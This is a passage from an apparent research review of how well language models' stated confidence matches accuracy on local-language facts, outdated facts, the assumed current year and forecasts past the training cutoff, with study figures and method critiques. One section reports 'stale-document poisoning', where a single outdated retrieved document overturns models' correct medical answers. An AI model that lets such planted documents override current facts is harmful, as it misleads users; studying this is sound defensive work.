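The English logic puzzles show that calibration can be this poor on hard questions without any local content. GPT-5.4's ECE on the puzzles was 0.483 for its confidence before answering and 0.286 for its confidence after, about as bad as on the local Marathi questions. Claude's was 0.341 before and 0.472 after. The comparison is rough because a 450-token output limit may have cut off some of the reasoning. Still, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the puzzles, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77, than on the local questions. This separation may therefore be worse on local questions than on other hard questions, although GPT-5.4's was also poor on English trivia.

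Kale's study also didn't ask the local questions in English. If the ECE stayed near 0.4 in English, the problem would be the content, but if it fell to the level of English trivia, the problem would be the use of Marathi.

### Testing content and language separately

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in nine languages, including Hungarian, Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese. It measured stated confidence as well as accuracy. For each language, the researchers sampled 400 Wikipedia articles that exist only in that language and took the 400 available in the most languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from the articles, and native speakers checked them, which left 841 language-specific questions and 1,306 general ones. Twelve models answered each question in the original language and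 in English translation. The table gives their average ECE.

| Language of the question | General facts | Language-specific facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| English | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The content of the questions made a difference of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 or less for the language. This comparison is the best evidence for the view that missing knowledge matters more than language. It covers more languages than Kale's study, and both kinds of question come from Wikipedia and were graded the same way.

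But the language-specific questions were also far harder. The F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, fell from 90 to 38 for GPT-4o, and from 75 to 22 on average across the twelve models. If confidence had not changed, the ECE would have risen by roughly as much as accuracy fell, or about 0.5. It rose by 0.37, so the models probably became less confident, though by less than their accuracy fell.

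A fair test of whether locality itself matters would include equally obscure subjects from English-speaking places, such as a county road in Ohio. If models were as overconfident about the road as about a village in Hungary, the problem would be a lack of text about a subject, regardless of where it is. Speakers of languages with little text would still be affected more, because more of the subjects they ask about have little written about them.

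*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from newer models. Native speakers used local sources to write its 1,064 questions about history, customs and culture in 11 language groups. All the facts predate 2024 and should not change. The ECE of stated confidence was 34% for GPT-5.2, 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68% for Qwen3-Next. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

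These questions include 151 in English about English-speaking cultures, and those were also difficult for models. GPT-5.5 had an F-score of 59 in English, 67 in French, 65 in Russian and 45 in Indonesian. Asking in English therefore does not guarantee a good result on local subjects.

However, MSQA probably exaggerates overconfidence in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues tested candidate questions on GPT-5 and two other models, and reviewed or replaced many that the models usually got right. This selection lowers accuracy but does not necessarily lower confidence. The calibration figures also do not fit the main results. Gemini got 68% of the questions right, so if it were consistently overconfident, its ECE could be at most 32%, but the reported figure is 39%. The calibration test may have used harder questions or a different prompt. MSQA also reports no matching results on translated questions,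 so it cannot show how much of the error comes from local content.

### How native questions change measured accuracy

MultiLoKo and INCLUDE-2.0 are much larger native benchmarks, but they measure only accuracy, so they cannot show whether a model is overconfident. They do show where a model's knowledge depends on the language of the question, which affects how confident the model should be.

For MultiLoKo, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally relevant subjects. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other questions into English. This allows two comparisons:

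language effect = accuracy on local questions in the local language − accuracy on the same questions in English

content effect = accuracy on local questions − accuracy on translated English questions, both in the local language

The language effect was positive for the best models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the local questions was 6 percentage points higher in the local language than in English, and GPT-4o's was 3 points higher. The content effect averaged close to zero, but in individual languages it reached about 20 points in either direction. A translated test can therefore make a model look much better or worse in a language than local questions would.

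Of the questions that a model got right in at least one of the two languages, it got fewer than half right in both, so its confidence on such questions should often change with the language. Similar confidence across languages is a good sign only when correct answers also stay correct across them. If a model knows a fact in Bengali but gives a wrong answer in English, equally high confidence in the English answer is a mistake.

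*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each paired with an English translation. It separates widely documented facts about a region from those found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional terms. In the original language, the four commercial models were 14.5 points less accurate on the locally sourced facts. Other questions, on subjects such as physics, have the same answer everywhere, so they help to isolate the effect of language.

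| Model | Region-independent questions: original / English | Locally sourced facts: original / English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% / 66.8% | 45.3% / 45.6% |

Llama did 10 points better in English on region-independent questions, but equally well in both languages on locally sourced facts. Relative to its English advantage, the original language therefore helped Llama by about 10 points on local facts. The same subtraction gives about 6 points for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either language.

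Zhang, Fei and colleagues (*The Masked Advantage*, 2026) tested around 80 models in 13 languages and reached a similar conclusion about accuracy. After they subtracted the general advantage of English, the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of the combinations they report. They conclude that poor results in a language need not mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

Their method may overstate this advantage, because their general questions were translated out of English and their local questions were translated into it. Let p be a model's general advantage in English, k the benefit of asking about local knowledge in the local language, and t the loss caused by translation. The differences between the local language and English are then

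general questions: −p − t

local questions: −p + k + t

Subtracting the first from the second gives k + 2t, so the difference overstates the effect of local knowledge, k, by twice the loss in translation, t. Zhang and colleagues kept only translations that native speakers rated highly, which should make t small. INCLUDE-2.0 translates only into English, so t cancels out if it is the same for both kinds of question. But t may be larger for questions about local customs than for questions about physics, and GPT-5.5 produced the translations without a full human check.

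In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked models which country a person, city or landmark belongs to. Llama-3-70B got 2.4% of questions wrong when asked in the language associated with the correct country, and 9.9% when asked in other languages. Part of this difference could come from guessing. A model that defaults to "Saudi Arabia" when answering in Arabic will be right about Saudi facts without having learned them. The researchers call for models that can identify which languages they are reliable in, but they do not measure the models' confidence.

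### What a translated benchmark can show about confidence

A translated benchmark can show whether confidence still matches accuracy when the same question appears in another language. The evidence that the match gets worse is stronger than Kale's results suggest. Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models on translated items and found that the effect depends on the type of question. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence fell by only 3.3. In Tamil, overconfidence on knowledge questions grew by 8.4 points, although the facts were the same as in English.

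The result also varies with who translated the questions. Overconfidence was 1.9 points higher than in English on human translations and 3.0 points higher on machine translations from the benchmarks' own makers, but it was no higher on translations that Du and colleagues made with a language model. These groups also differ in tasks and languages. In MultiLoKo, every model scored lower on average with Google Translate than with human translation. Kale also used Google Translate, so translation errors could explain some of the small increase in ECE from English to Marathi.

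Translating an English test cannot add subjects that the test never covered. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined when this matters for accuracy, using 29 models and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on a translated American exam helped predict results on Swedish entrance and licensing exams, even after the researchers accounted for model size and reading ability in Swedish. They did not significantly improve predictions for a test of facts about Sweden. That test was also the only one without answer options, so its format may partly explain this.

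This helps to explain why studies disagree about whether translated tests are good enough. Models ranked in the same order on MultiLoKo's translated English questions as on its local ones, so a translated test may be adequate for choosing the best model overall. But calibration concerns each model's level of confidence as well as its rank. A developer who tested only widely known facts would miss the much larger errors that Jiang, Zhu and colleagues found on language-specific ones, and a confidence threshold chosen on translated questions could fail on requests that speakers write themselves. Grimbly limits the findings on African languages to translated benchmarks because models may behave differently on tasks originally written in those languages.

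## Whether confidence falls when a fact has gone out of date

A fact that changes after the training cutoff can be among the best-covered subjects in the training data, unlike local matters, which are hard because little text covers them. But all the text about that fact predates the change, so confidence that was justified at the cutoff may be misplaced later.

To stay calibrated, the model would have to discount its confidence for the time since the cutoff:

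confidence today = confidence at the cutoff × P(the fact has not changed since)

Suppose a model was right to be 90% confident at its training cutoff about who coaches a football club, and 40% of such coaches leave within two years. Two years later, its confidence should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This ignores the small chance that a wrong answer has since become right. Either the model can estimate this reduction itself, or someone has to supply it.

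### Predicting how long a fact lasts

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) was an early attempt to use a method outside the model to lower its confidence when a fact may be out of date. Zhang and Choi used 322 questions from real web searches, 157 of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. They tested two systems built on 2018 knowledge: T5, which answers from memory, and DPR, which looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5's accuracy was 36% when graded against the 2018 answers and 17% against the 2021 answers, while DPR's fell from 38% to 17%. The expected calibration error (ECE) of both systems roughly doubled.

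Zhang and Choi then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict how long a fact stays true, using dated histories of facts from the public database Wikidata. For each question, BERT assigns probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. They multiplied the system's original confidence by the probability that the fact lasts at least three years, the gap between 2018 and 2021. For comparison, they also subtracted a fixed amount from every confidence value, chosen to lower total confidence by as much as the first method did. The last column of the table shows the 2021 accuracy among answers accepted at the confidence threshold that gave 55% accuracy in 2018.

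| System | Adjustment | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2% |
| T5 | Same subtraction for every question | 0.180 | 0.757 | 30.5% |
| T5 | Predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3% |
| T5 | Perfect knowledge of which facts changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 47.8% |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4% |
| DPR | Same subtraction for every question | 0.259 | 0.627 | 25.6% |
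| DPR | Predicted duration | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5% |
| DPR | Perfect knowledge of which facts changed | 0.172 | 0.708 | 38.7% |

The paper reports that its approach cuts ECE by 50–60%. In the table, predicted durations cut ECE by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. The larger cuts of 56% and 60% require perfect knowledge of which facts changed, which no real system has.

Lowering every confidence by the same amount can match average confidence to average accuracy, but it ignores that team captains change more often than capital cities. Suppose a model was 80% confident and 80% accurate on both subjects in 2018, and that by 2021 all the capitals but only a quarter of the captains are still the same. The model is now right about 80% of the capitals and 20% of the captains. Subtracting 0.3 from each confidence gives 0.5, which is too low for capitals and too high for captains. With equal numbers of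 questions on the two subjects, the ECE would still be zero, because half of the answers are right, but the AUROC would be only 0.5. Multiplying each confidence by the chance that the answer is unchanged gives 0.8 for capitals and 0.2 for captains, and an AUROC of 0.8.

The measured advantage in ECE may also arise because the method that uses predicted durations multiplies confidence, while the method it is compared with subtracts a fixed amount. If half of all facts change regardless of the model's confidence in them, answers given at 0.9 should drop by 0.45 and answers given at 0.3 by only 0.15, so subtracting a fixed amount is wrong even when all facts age at the same rate. Multiplying every value by the same factor would have been a fairer comparison. That couldn't have changed the AUROC, so DPR's rise from 0.629 to 0.654 does suggest that the predicted durations added information about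 particular questions. The evidence is thin, however, because T5's AUROC did not rise and each system got only about 55 questions right in 2021.

The method cannot predict an unusually early change, ignores how long the answer had already been true in 2018, and needs someone to enter the time gap. Zhang and Choi compared it with GPT-4, then a new model, which often declined to answer on its own. GPT-4 declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. The difference suggests that it may have been able to distinguish, to some extent, which facts change, but declining 86% of all questions is a crude way to use that ability.

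Models can learn to be less confident about facts that are more likely to have changed. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) compared models on questions about future years. When the training text covered many years evenly, uncertainty grew as the questions moved further into the future, especially for facts that change often. Adding the date to the training text improved this for the first few years after training. Another model in the comparison remained confident in its wrong answers.

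### A probe for changed facts

Most models aren't trained on dated text of this kind. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (May 2026) tests whether ordinary models nevertheless contain information about which facts have changed. The researchers took dated histories from Wikidata for 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They used these histories to write 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They labelled a fact as changed if the correct answer at a model's training cutoff differed from the correct answer in April 2026, whether or not the model had ever learned the earlier answer.

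The researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the answer, using 80% of the facts for training and the rest for testing. They kept only questions about years after the cutoff, because a probe could otherwise do well using just the year in the question. Including earlier years raised the AUROC to between 0.94 and 0.98.

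On the later years alone, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93, where AUROC is the chance that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Eleven methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from random scores.

The researchers prefer the interpretation that models encode ageing along a direction in the hidden states that confidence does not depend on, rather than that models do not detect ageing at all. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty, but this is weak evidence because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Removing those two directions from the hidden states is a better test. It changed the AUROC for detecting changed facts by at most 0.002, and removing ten directions for each property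 also made little difference.

The near-chance scores of the other methods are not evidence that models are as confident in outdated answers as in correct ones. By the paper's count, the six models answered only 8% to 24% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly, although automatic matching may have missed some right answers. A good confidence signal would be low on most of those questions too, so it would not separate them from questions about changed facts.

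Comparing outdated answers directly with correct ones is more informative. The researchers examined cases where a model named someone who had left a post before the model's cutoff, and the post then changed hands again. Measured by the spread of probability over the next token, an average of 31% of these outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer. If the two kinds of answer had the same distribution of confidence, the figure would be 50%. Confidence was therefore somewhat lower on the outdated answers, but far from low enough to identify them reliably. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of them.

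### Change, or facts that tend to change

The hidden states can't contain a record of a change after the cutoff, unless some of the training text is newer than the stated cutoff. But they can contain clues that a change was likely. For example, football clubs replace coaches often, and a prime minister may have been facing an election when the data ended. The probe learns from the researchers' labels which clues go with change. The question is how much the probe detects beyond the kinds of fact that change often.

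The most useful control is a baseline that sees nothing inside the model. It counts how often a fact changed before the cutoff, which gives a yearly rate ρ, and computes the chance of at least one change in the t years between the cutoff and the year in the question:

score = 1 − exp(−ρt)

A post whose holder changed once every four years has ρ = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.39 after two years. On facts with at least one earlier change, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.71, better than every method based on confidence, while the probe had 0.91. The baseline cannot rank the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.78 on those questions, so it detects more than how often a fact changed in the past.

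The probe also works beyond the original four types of fact. When the researchers extended the data to 18 types and tested each probe on a type it had not been trained on, the average AUROC was 0.82. The probe also gave low scores when a model named a former office holder even though the fact had not changed since the cutoff, so it was not just detecting old names.

Another control compares pairs of models with different cutoffs on facts that changed between the two dates, so each fact is outdated only for the older model. On identical questions, the older model's score was higher in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe detects what each model knows. One comparison also used 985 questions, while a fifth of the full set is only about 700. Unless the researchers used cross-validation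 here, many of the questions must have come from the probes' training data.

None of the controls rules out a richer version of the baseline as an explanation for the probe's results. The baseline omits term limits, election dates and how long the current holder has served, all of which a hidden state could reflect. The probe is probably best understood as estimating the risk that a fact has changed. That is enough for calibration, because this risk is what a model needs to discount its confidence. The two readings are then compatible, since the hidden states contain much of the information needed for the discount but the model's confidence reflects little of it.

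In practice, the probe is moderately better than simple methods. In a simulation where a system could check 20% of its answers against Wikidata, it caught 63% of the outdated facts when it used the probe to choose which answers to check. It caught 49% with the frequency baseline, 45% with uncertainty about the first token and 20% with random choice. Judging from the simulation's figures, the models got about 65% of the questions right unaided. This does not fit the low accuracy in the paper's counts, so the two analyses must have scored answers differently. All the questions were in English.

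### What models know and what they claim to know

A model could lower its confidence on everything after its knowledge ends, even without identifying which facts have changed. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated US financial facts from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. These facts do not go out of date, because a figure such as inflation in June 2023 has one fixed answer. The test shows whether a model can detect where its knowledge ends.

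The researchers wrote four prompts for each fact. The first offered up to four values to choose from. The second asked the model to recall the value and listed each option twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with an admission of not knowing it, so the model's choice included both an answer and a claim about whether it knew that answer. The table below uses these two prompts. The other two asked for a prediction in the same paired form, one without a date and one with an instruction to answer as of an earlier date. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, leaving out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27%. They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter before its accuracy dropped below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and the score from guessing.

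| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know | Before knowledge ends: disclaimed | Before knowledge ends: accuracy on disclaimed facts | After knowledge ends: disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 22% | 31% | 78% |

GPT-5's accuracy and the share of facts it claimed to know both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff, and it disclaimed knowledge of all later facts. Its confidence errors were in the earlier period, where it was right on three-quarters of the facts it claimed not to know. For share prices, it chose the right value 59% of the time but claimed to know the value only 5% of the time.

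Part of this apparent modesty comes from the test. Correcting for guesses lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to about 67%, since (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.67. Recognising Intel's closing price among four options is also easier than producing it, so a model might select the right number and still be correct to say that it doesn't know the price. The same correction makes Llama look worse. Its accuracy becomes about 22%, less than half its claim rate of 48%. Two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters claimed to know about 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was only about ten points above guessing. (The comparison is rough, because the claim rates cover all 2,226 facts.)

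Llama's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing for facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge of facts up to the first quarter of 2023. Its stated cutoff is December 2023. A confidence threshold based on these claims would have accepted guesses about facts from a period of nearly two years. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to a change in the questions, because from 2021 onwards Qian and colleagues sampled many more economic figures and share prices, and interest rate decisions fell from 25% of the facts to 6%.

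Claims of knowledge also depend on the date in the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the one in question, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

### Which year the model takes it to be

A model that treats the end of its training data as the present would have no basis for lowering its confidence to account for the time since then. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as current in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They asked for the current year directly, and they also gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the tense of the verb it predicted next. The most likely next word is "was" after an early year and "is" or "will" after a late one. The model's implied current year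 is the first year for which present and future forms are more probable than past ones.

Across 13 models without instruction tuning, the year implied by verb tense was on average only ten months from the end of the training data. Models answered the direct question consistently only after instruction tuning. Before tuning, OLMo2-1B's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings of the question, but afterwards its answer was always 2023. Both measures therefore give a date close to the end of training, which is wrong for anyone using the model later.

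Telling a model the date affects the year it states more than the verb tenses it uses. The researchers put each year from 1900 to 2250 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with such prompts then stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the figures were 100% and 53%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years and editing the model's weights also failed to change both measures together.

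The 1.7% figure exaggerates the practical problem, because a deployed model needs to move its assumed date forward by only a few years, not to 1900 or 2250. When the prompt gave 2029, the small model's implied year was also 2029. Verb tense is also a narrow test. It shows that a model can state today's date without adjusting everything that depends on it, but it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence in a prime minister's name would fall.

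### Changes shortly before the cutoff

A model can still give the old answer even when its training data include the change, because years of text support the old answer and only weeks or months of text support the new one. Phan and Nguyen found that at least 20 of 67 models had learned about Vietnam's 2025 provincial reform, but 14 of those 20 still used the old provinces by default. When asked plain questions about old addresses, these 14 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

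Where the date appeared also mattered. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and turned off step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. When reasoning was on and the question included "as of" and the date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. This agrees with the verb tense results, where a date in the system prompt changed what a model said about the present more than how it used the present. Each model answered each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

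Phan and Nguyen scored only answers, but they describe work by Hossain and colleagues (2026) that used the models' probabilities. In 4% to 10% of the cases tested, four open models without instruction tuning gave an earlier office holder a higher probability than a newer one they also knew. Confidence read from the probabilities would therefore favour the outdated name in those cases. Putting a date before the question reversed the order in 61% to 81% of them.

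The probe for changed facts was less accurate for facts with fewer dated mentions in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The researchers counted how often a fact's office holders appeared near a date. The AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Dolma is only a stand-in for the models' real training data, but if the pattern holds, warnings about outdated answers will be least reliable for officials and institutions that few dated pages mention, as is common in low-resource languages.

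### Looking up the answer

Many developers would say that a model shouldn't answer questions from memory when the facts may have changed. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, so a current document can replace an outdated memory. The model's confidence then has to reflect whether the document is still valid.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested models on 317 reversals of earlier rules or advice in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each question without a document and kept the ones a model got right. Then they added one short, dated statement of the old recommendation and asked again. On medical questions, the outdated statement overturned 30% of the correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 37% of those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.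 When they also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' own knowledge, the rates were 66% and 75%.

The lower rates measure more fairly how well a model judges old evidence, since a model that obeys the instruction is doing what the prompt asks. They come from only 53 and 51 questions, but they are high given that the evidence was a single sentence with an old date on it. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

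When given a current document and told to follow it, six models each correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. Retrieval therefore works well when the search finds the current version, but it introduces new errors when it doesn't.

The models made little use of dates. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed them the same document with two dates for "today", one before the advice changed and one after. A perfect model would give the old answer on the first date and the new answer on the second. The share of old answers fell by only 4 to 14 percentage points between the two dates. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. That task is much easier because the model only has to compare two dates. Without the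 stated date, the model has to know that the advice changed, and retrieval was meant to supply that knowledge.

Labelling a document as doubtful did not reliably stop a model from using it in an answer. When asked to judge the documents separately, the smaller Qwen model usually labelled outdated ones "uncertain", yet it often followed them when answering. The smaller Llama model labelled outdated documents "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

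Prior knowledge of a change seems to reduce outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from both before and after the Vietnamese reform. Small models without prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, while five models with it did so at most 5% of the time. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so prior knowledge may not be the whole reason. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues with one current and two outdated documents, ranking newer documents higher cut the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

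Newer documents do not guarantee good calibration. When Zhang and Choi replaced DPR's 2018 Wikipedia with the 2021 version, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.433 to 0.370. ECE fell to 0.235 when they kept the old Wikipedia and lowered confidence according to how long each fact was predicted to stay true. DPR is much weaker than current systems, and no comparable figures exist for a current model that searches the web.

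The two remedies can also be combined. Zhang and Choi used DPR to search the 2021 Wikipedia when the predicted duration implied at least a 50% chance that the answer had changed, and otherwise had T5 answer from memory. This combination searched for 46% of questions and got 20.5% right, compared with 17.4% for T5 alone and 19.6% for searching every time. They also applied the discount to documents, measuring elapsed time from the article's date instead of the end of training. A ten-year-old page can then still be good evidence for a mountain's height, but not for the name of a head coach.

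## Whether confidence is calibrated on events after the training cutoff

A model has learned no answer to a question about an event after its training cutoff, whereas it can repeat an old answer when a fact has changed. Its accuracy should therefore fall on questions about later events. This is a calibration failure only if its confidence doesn't fall to match, so a test has to measure how far each one falls.

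Most studies use forecasting questions, such as whether a bill will pass by a given date, and pick ones whose outcome is already public when the model is tested. The model usually gives the probability of "yes", so a forecast of 0.2 means 80% confidence in "no".

### What a worse score can mean

Many forecasting studies report only the Brier score, which also depends on things other than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same probability. If group k holds n_k of the n forecasts, all at probability p_k, and a share o_k of its events happened, then

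Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

where o is the share of all the events that happened. The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in how often their events happened, and it lowers the score. The third, called uncertainty, depends only on the events and peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen. A model that knew every outcome for certain would have a calibration error of 0 and a resolution equal to the uncertainty, for a score of 0.

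Suppose half of the events happen, and a hypothetical model is equally accurate when it leans towards "yes" and when it leans towards "no". The table shows its results before the cutoff and two possible results after it.

| | Before the cutoff | After: confidence falls too | After: confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its answer | 87% | 60% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 60% | 70% |
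| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Resolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The Brier score rises from 0.11 to 0.24 in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. In the first, the model has lost knowledge but remains perfectly calibrated. In the second, it has lost less knowledge but has become overconfident by 17 percentage points.

### A jump at each model's own cutoff

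The scores of 0.11 and 0.24 are averages from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. Human forecasters on the site scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only predictions from each question's first two weeks. This small difference suggests that the later questions were barely harder, so most of the much larger rise in the models' scores must come from not knowing the outcomes.

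The rise also comes at a different date for each model. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. On questions settled between the two cutoffs, in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two scored about the same on questions settled after both cutoffs (0.23 and 0.21).

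The paper mainly tested whether a prompt can make a model answer as if it had not been trained on an outcome. When Li, Wang and colleagues instructed the models to use only information from before January 2023, 52% of the gap between the two sets remained. (Their comparison with human forecasters labels the 0.11 as the score under this instruction, but it is almost certainly the score without it, because 52% of 0.13 is about 0.07, which matches the gaps they report elsewhere for the instruction.) As in the financial test by Qian and colleagues, an earlier date in the prompt did not eliminate the influence of later information, so researchers can't use such a prompt to turn old questions into a test on unknown events.

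These results are strong evidence that forecasting scores depend on memorized outcomes. They don't show whether the models became overconfident, because the paper gives neither an ECE nor a decomposition of the Brier score. One pair of examples suggests that confidence can fall appropriately. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 to a new country joining NATO in 2023, citing memorized ratifications. Asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it estimated that about one country a month had been signing, which gives a probability of 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63, and answered 0.67. No country signed, and the paper presents this as a failure, but a third of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.67 should not happen.

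### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on events before and after the training cutoff. Its test, CUSP, draws on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Each multiple-choice question describes a research problem and asks which of four approaches will solve it by a given date. The table gives results for three models on a random sample of 500 advances, without web search. Mean confidence is accuracy plus the published overconfidence gap, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

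| Model (stated cutoff) | Accuracy: before / after | Mean confidence: before / after | Overconfidence gap (points): before / after | ECE: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | 85% / 82% | 85% / 82% | +0.3 / −0.5 | 4.0% / 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January 2025) | 77% / 72% | 72% / 71% | −5.1 / −0.8 | 7.4% / 4.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (July 2024) | 67% / 57% | 92% / 90% | +24.6 / +33.2 | 25.2% / 33.2% |

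GPT-5.4's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell by 5 points while its confidence barely changed, but its calibration improved because it had been underconfident before the cutoff. DeepSeek was severely overconfident both before and after its cutoff. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 8 points, although chance may explain much of that rise, because the sample has only 119 advances from before its cutoff. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 10 points on this sample and by 3 points on the full set of questions.

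Across the full set, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was only 3 to 6 points lower after the cutoff for the four models that had advances on both sides of their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cutoff can't fully explain how well models do. The drop was probably small because the models remembered few of these papers. When asked whether a given advance would happen, they were right 48% to 53% of the time both before and after the cutoff, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A general understanding of a field helps with the multiple-choice questions, and it still helps after the cutoff. CUSP is therefore a good test of calibration on new research but a weak test of how confidence changes when a model can no longer rely on what it remembers.

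The paper's calibration figures for the yes/no questions are less useful. The original questions all have the answer "yes", since they describe published results, and the altered versions all count as "no". A model that tends to say "no" looks overconfident on the original questions and much better calibrated on the altered ones. GPT-5.4's ECE rose from 0.109 to 0.152 across the cutoff on the original questions and fell from 0.338 to 0.211 on the altered ones. An altered question counts as "no" if the source abstract doesn't support it, even though another paper might.

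*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it splits Claude Opus's Brier score into its parts. The study collected probabilities from four Claude models and two older Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

| Part of the score | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled from June 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
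| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

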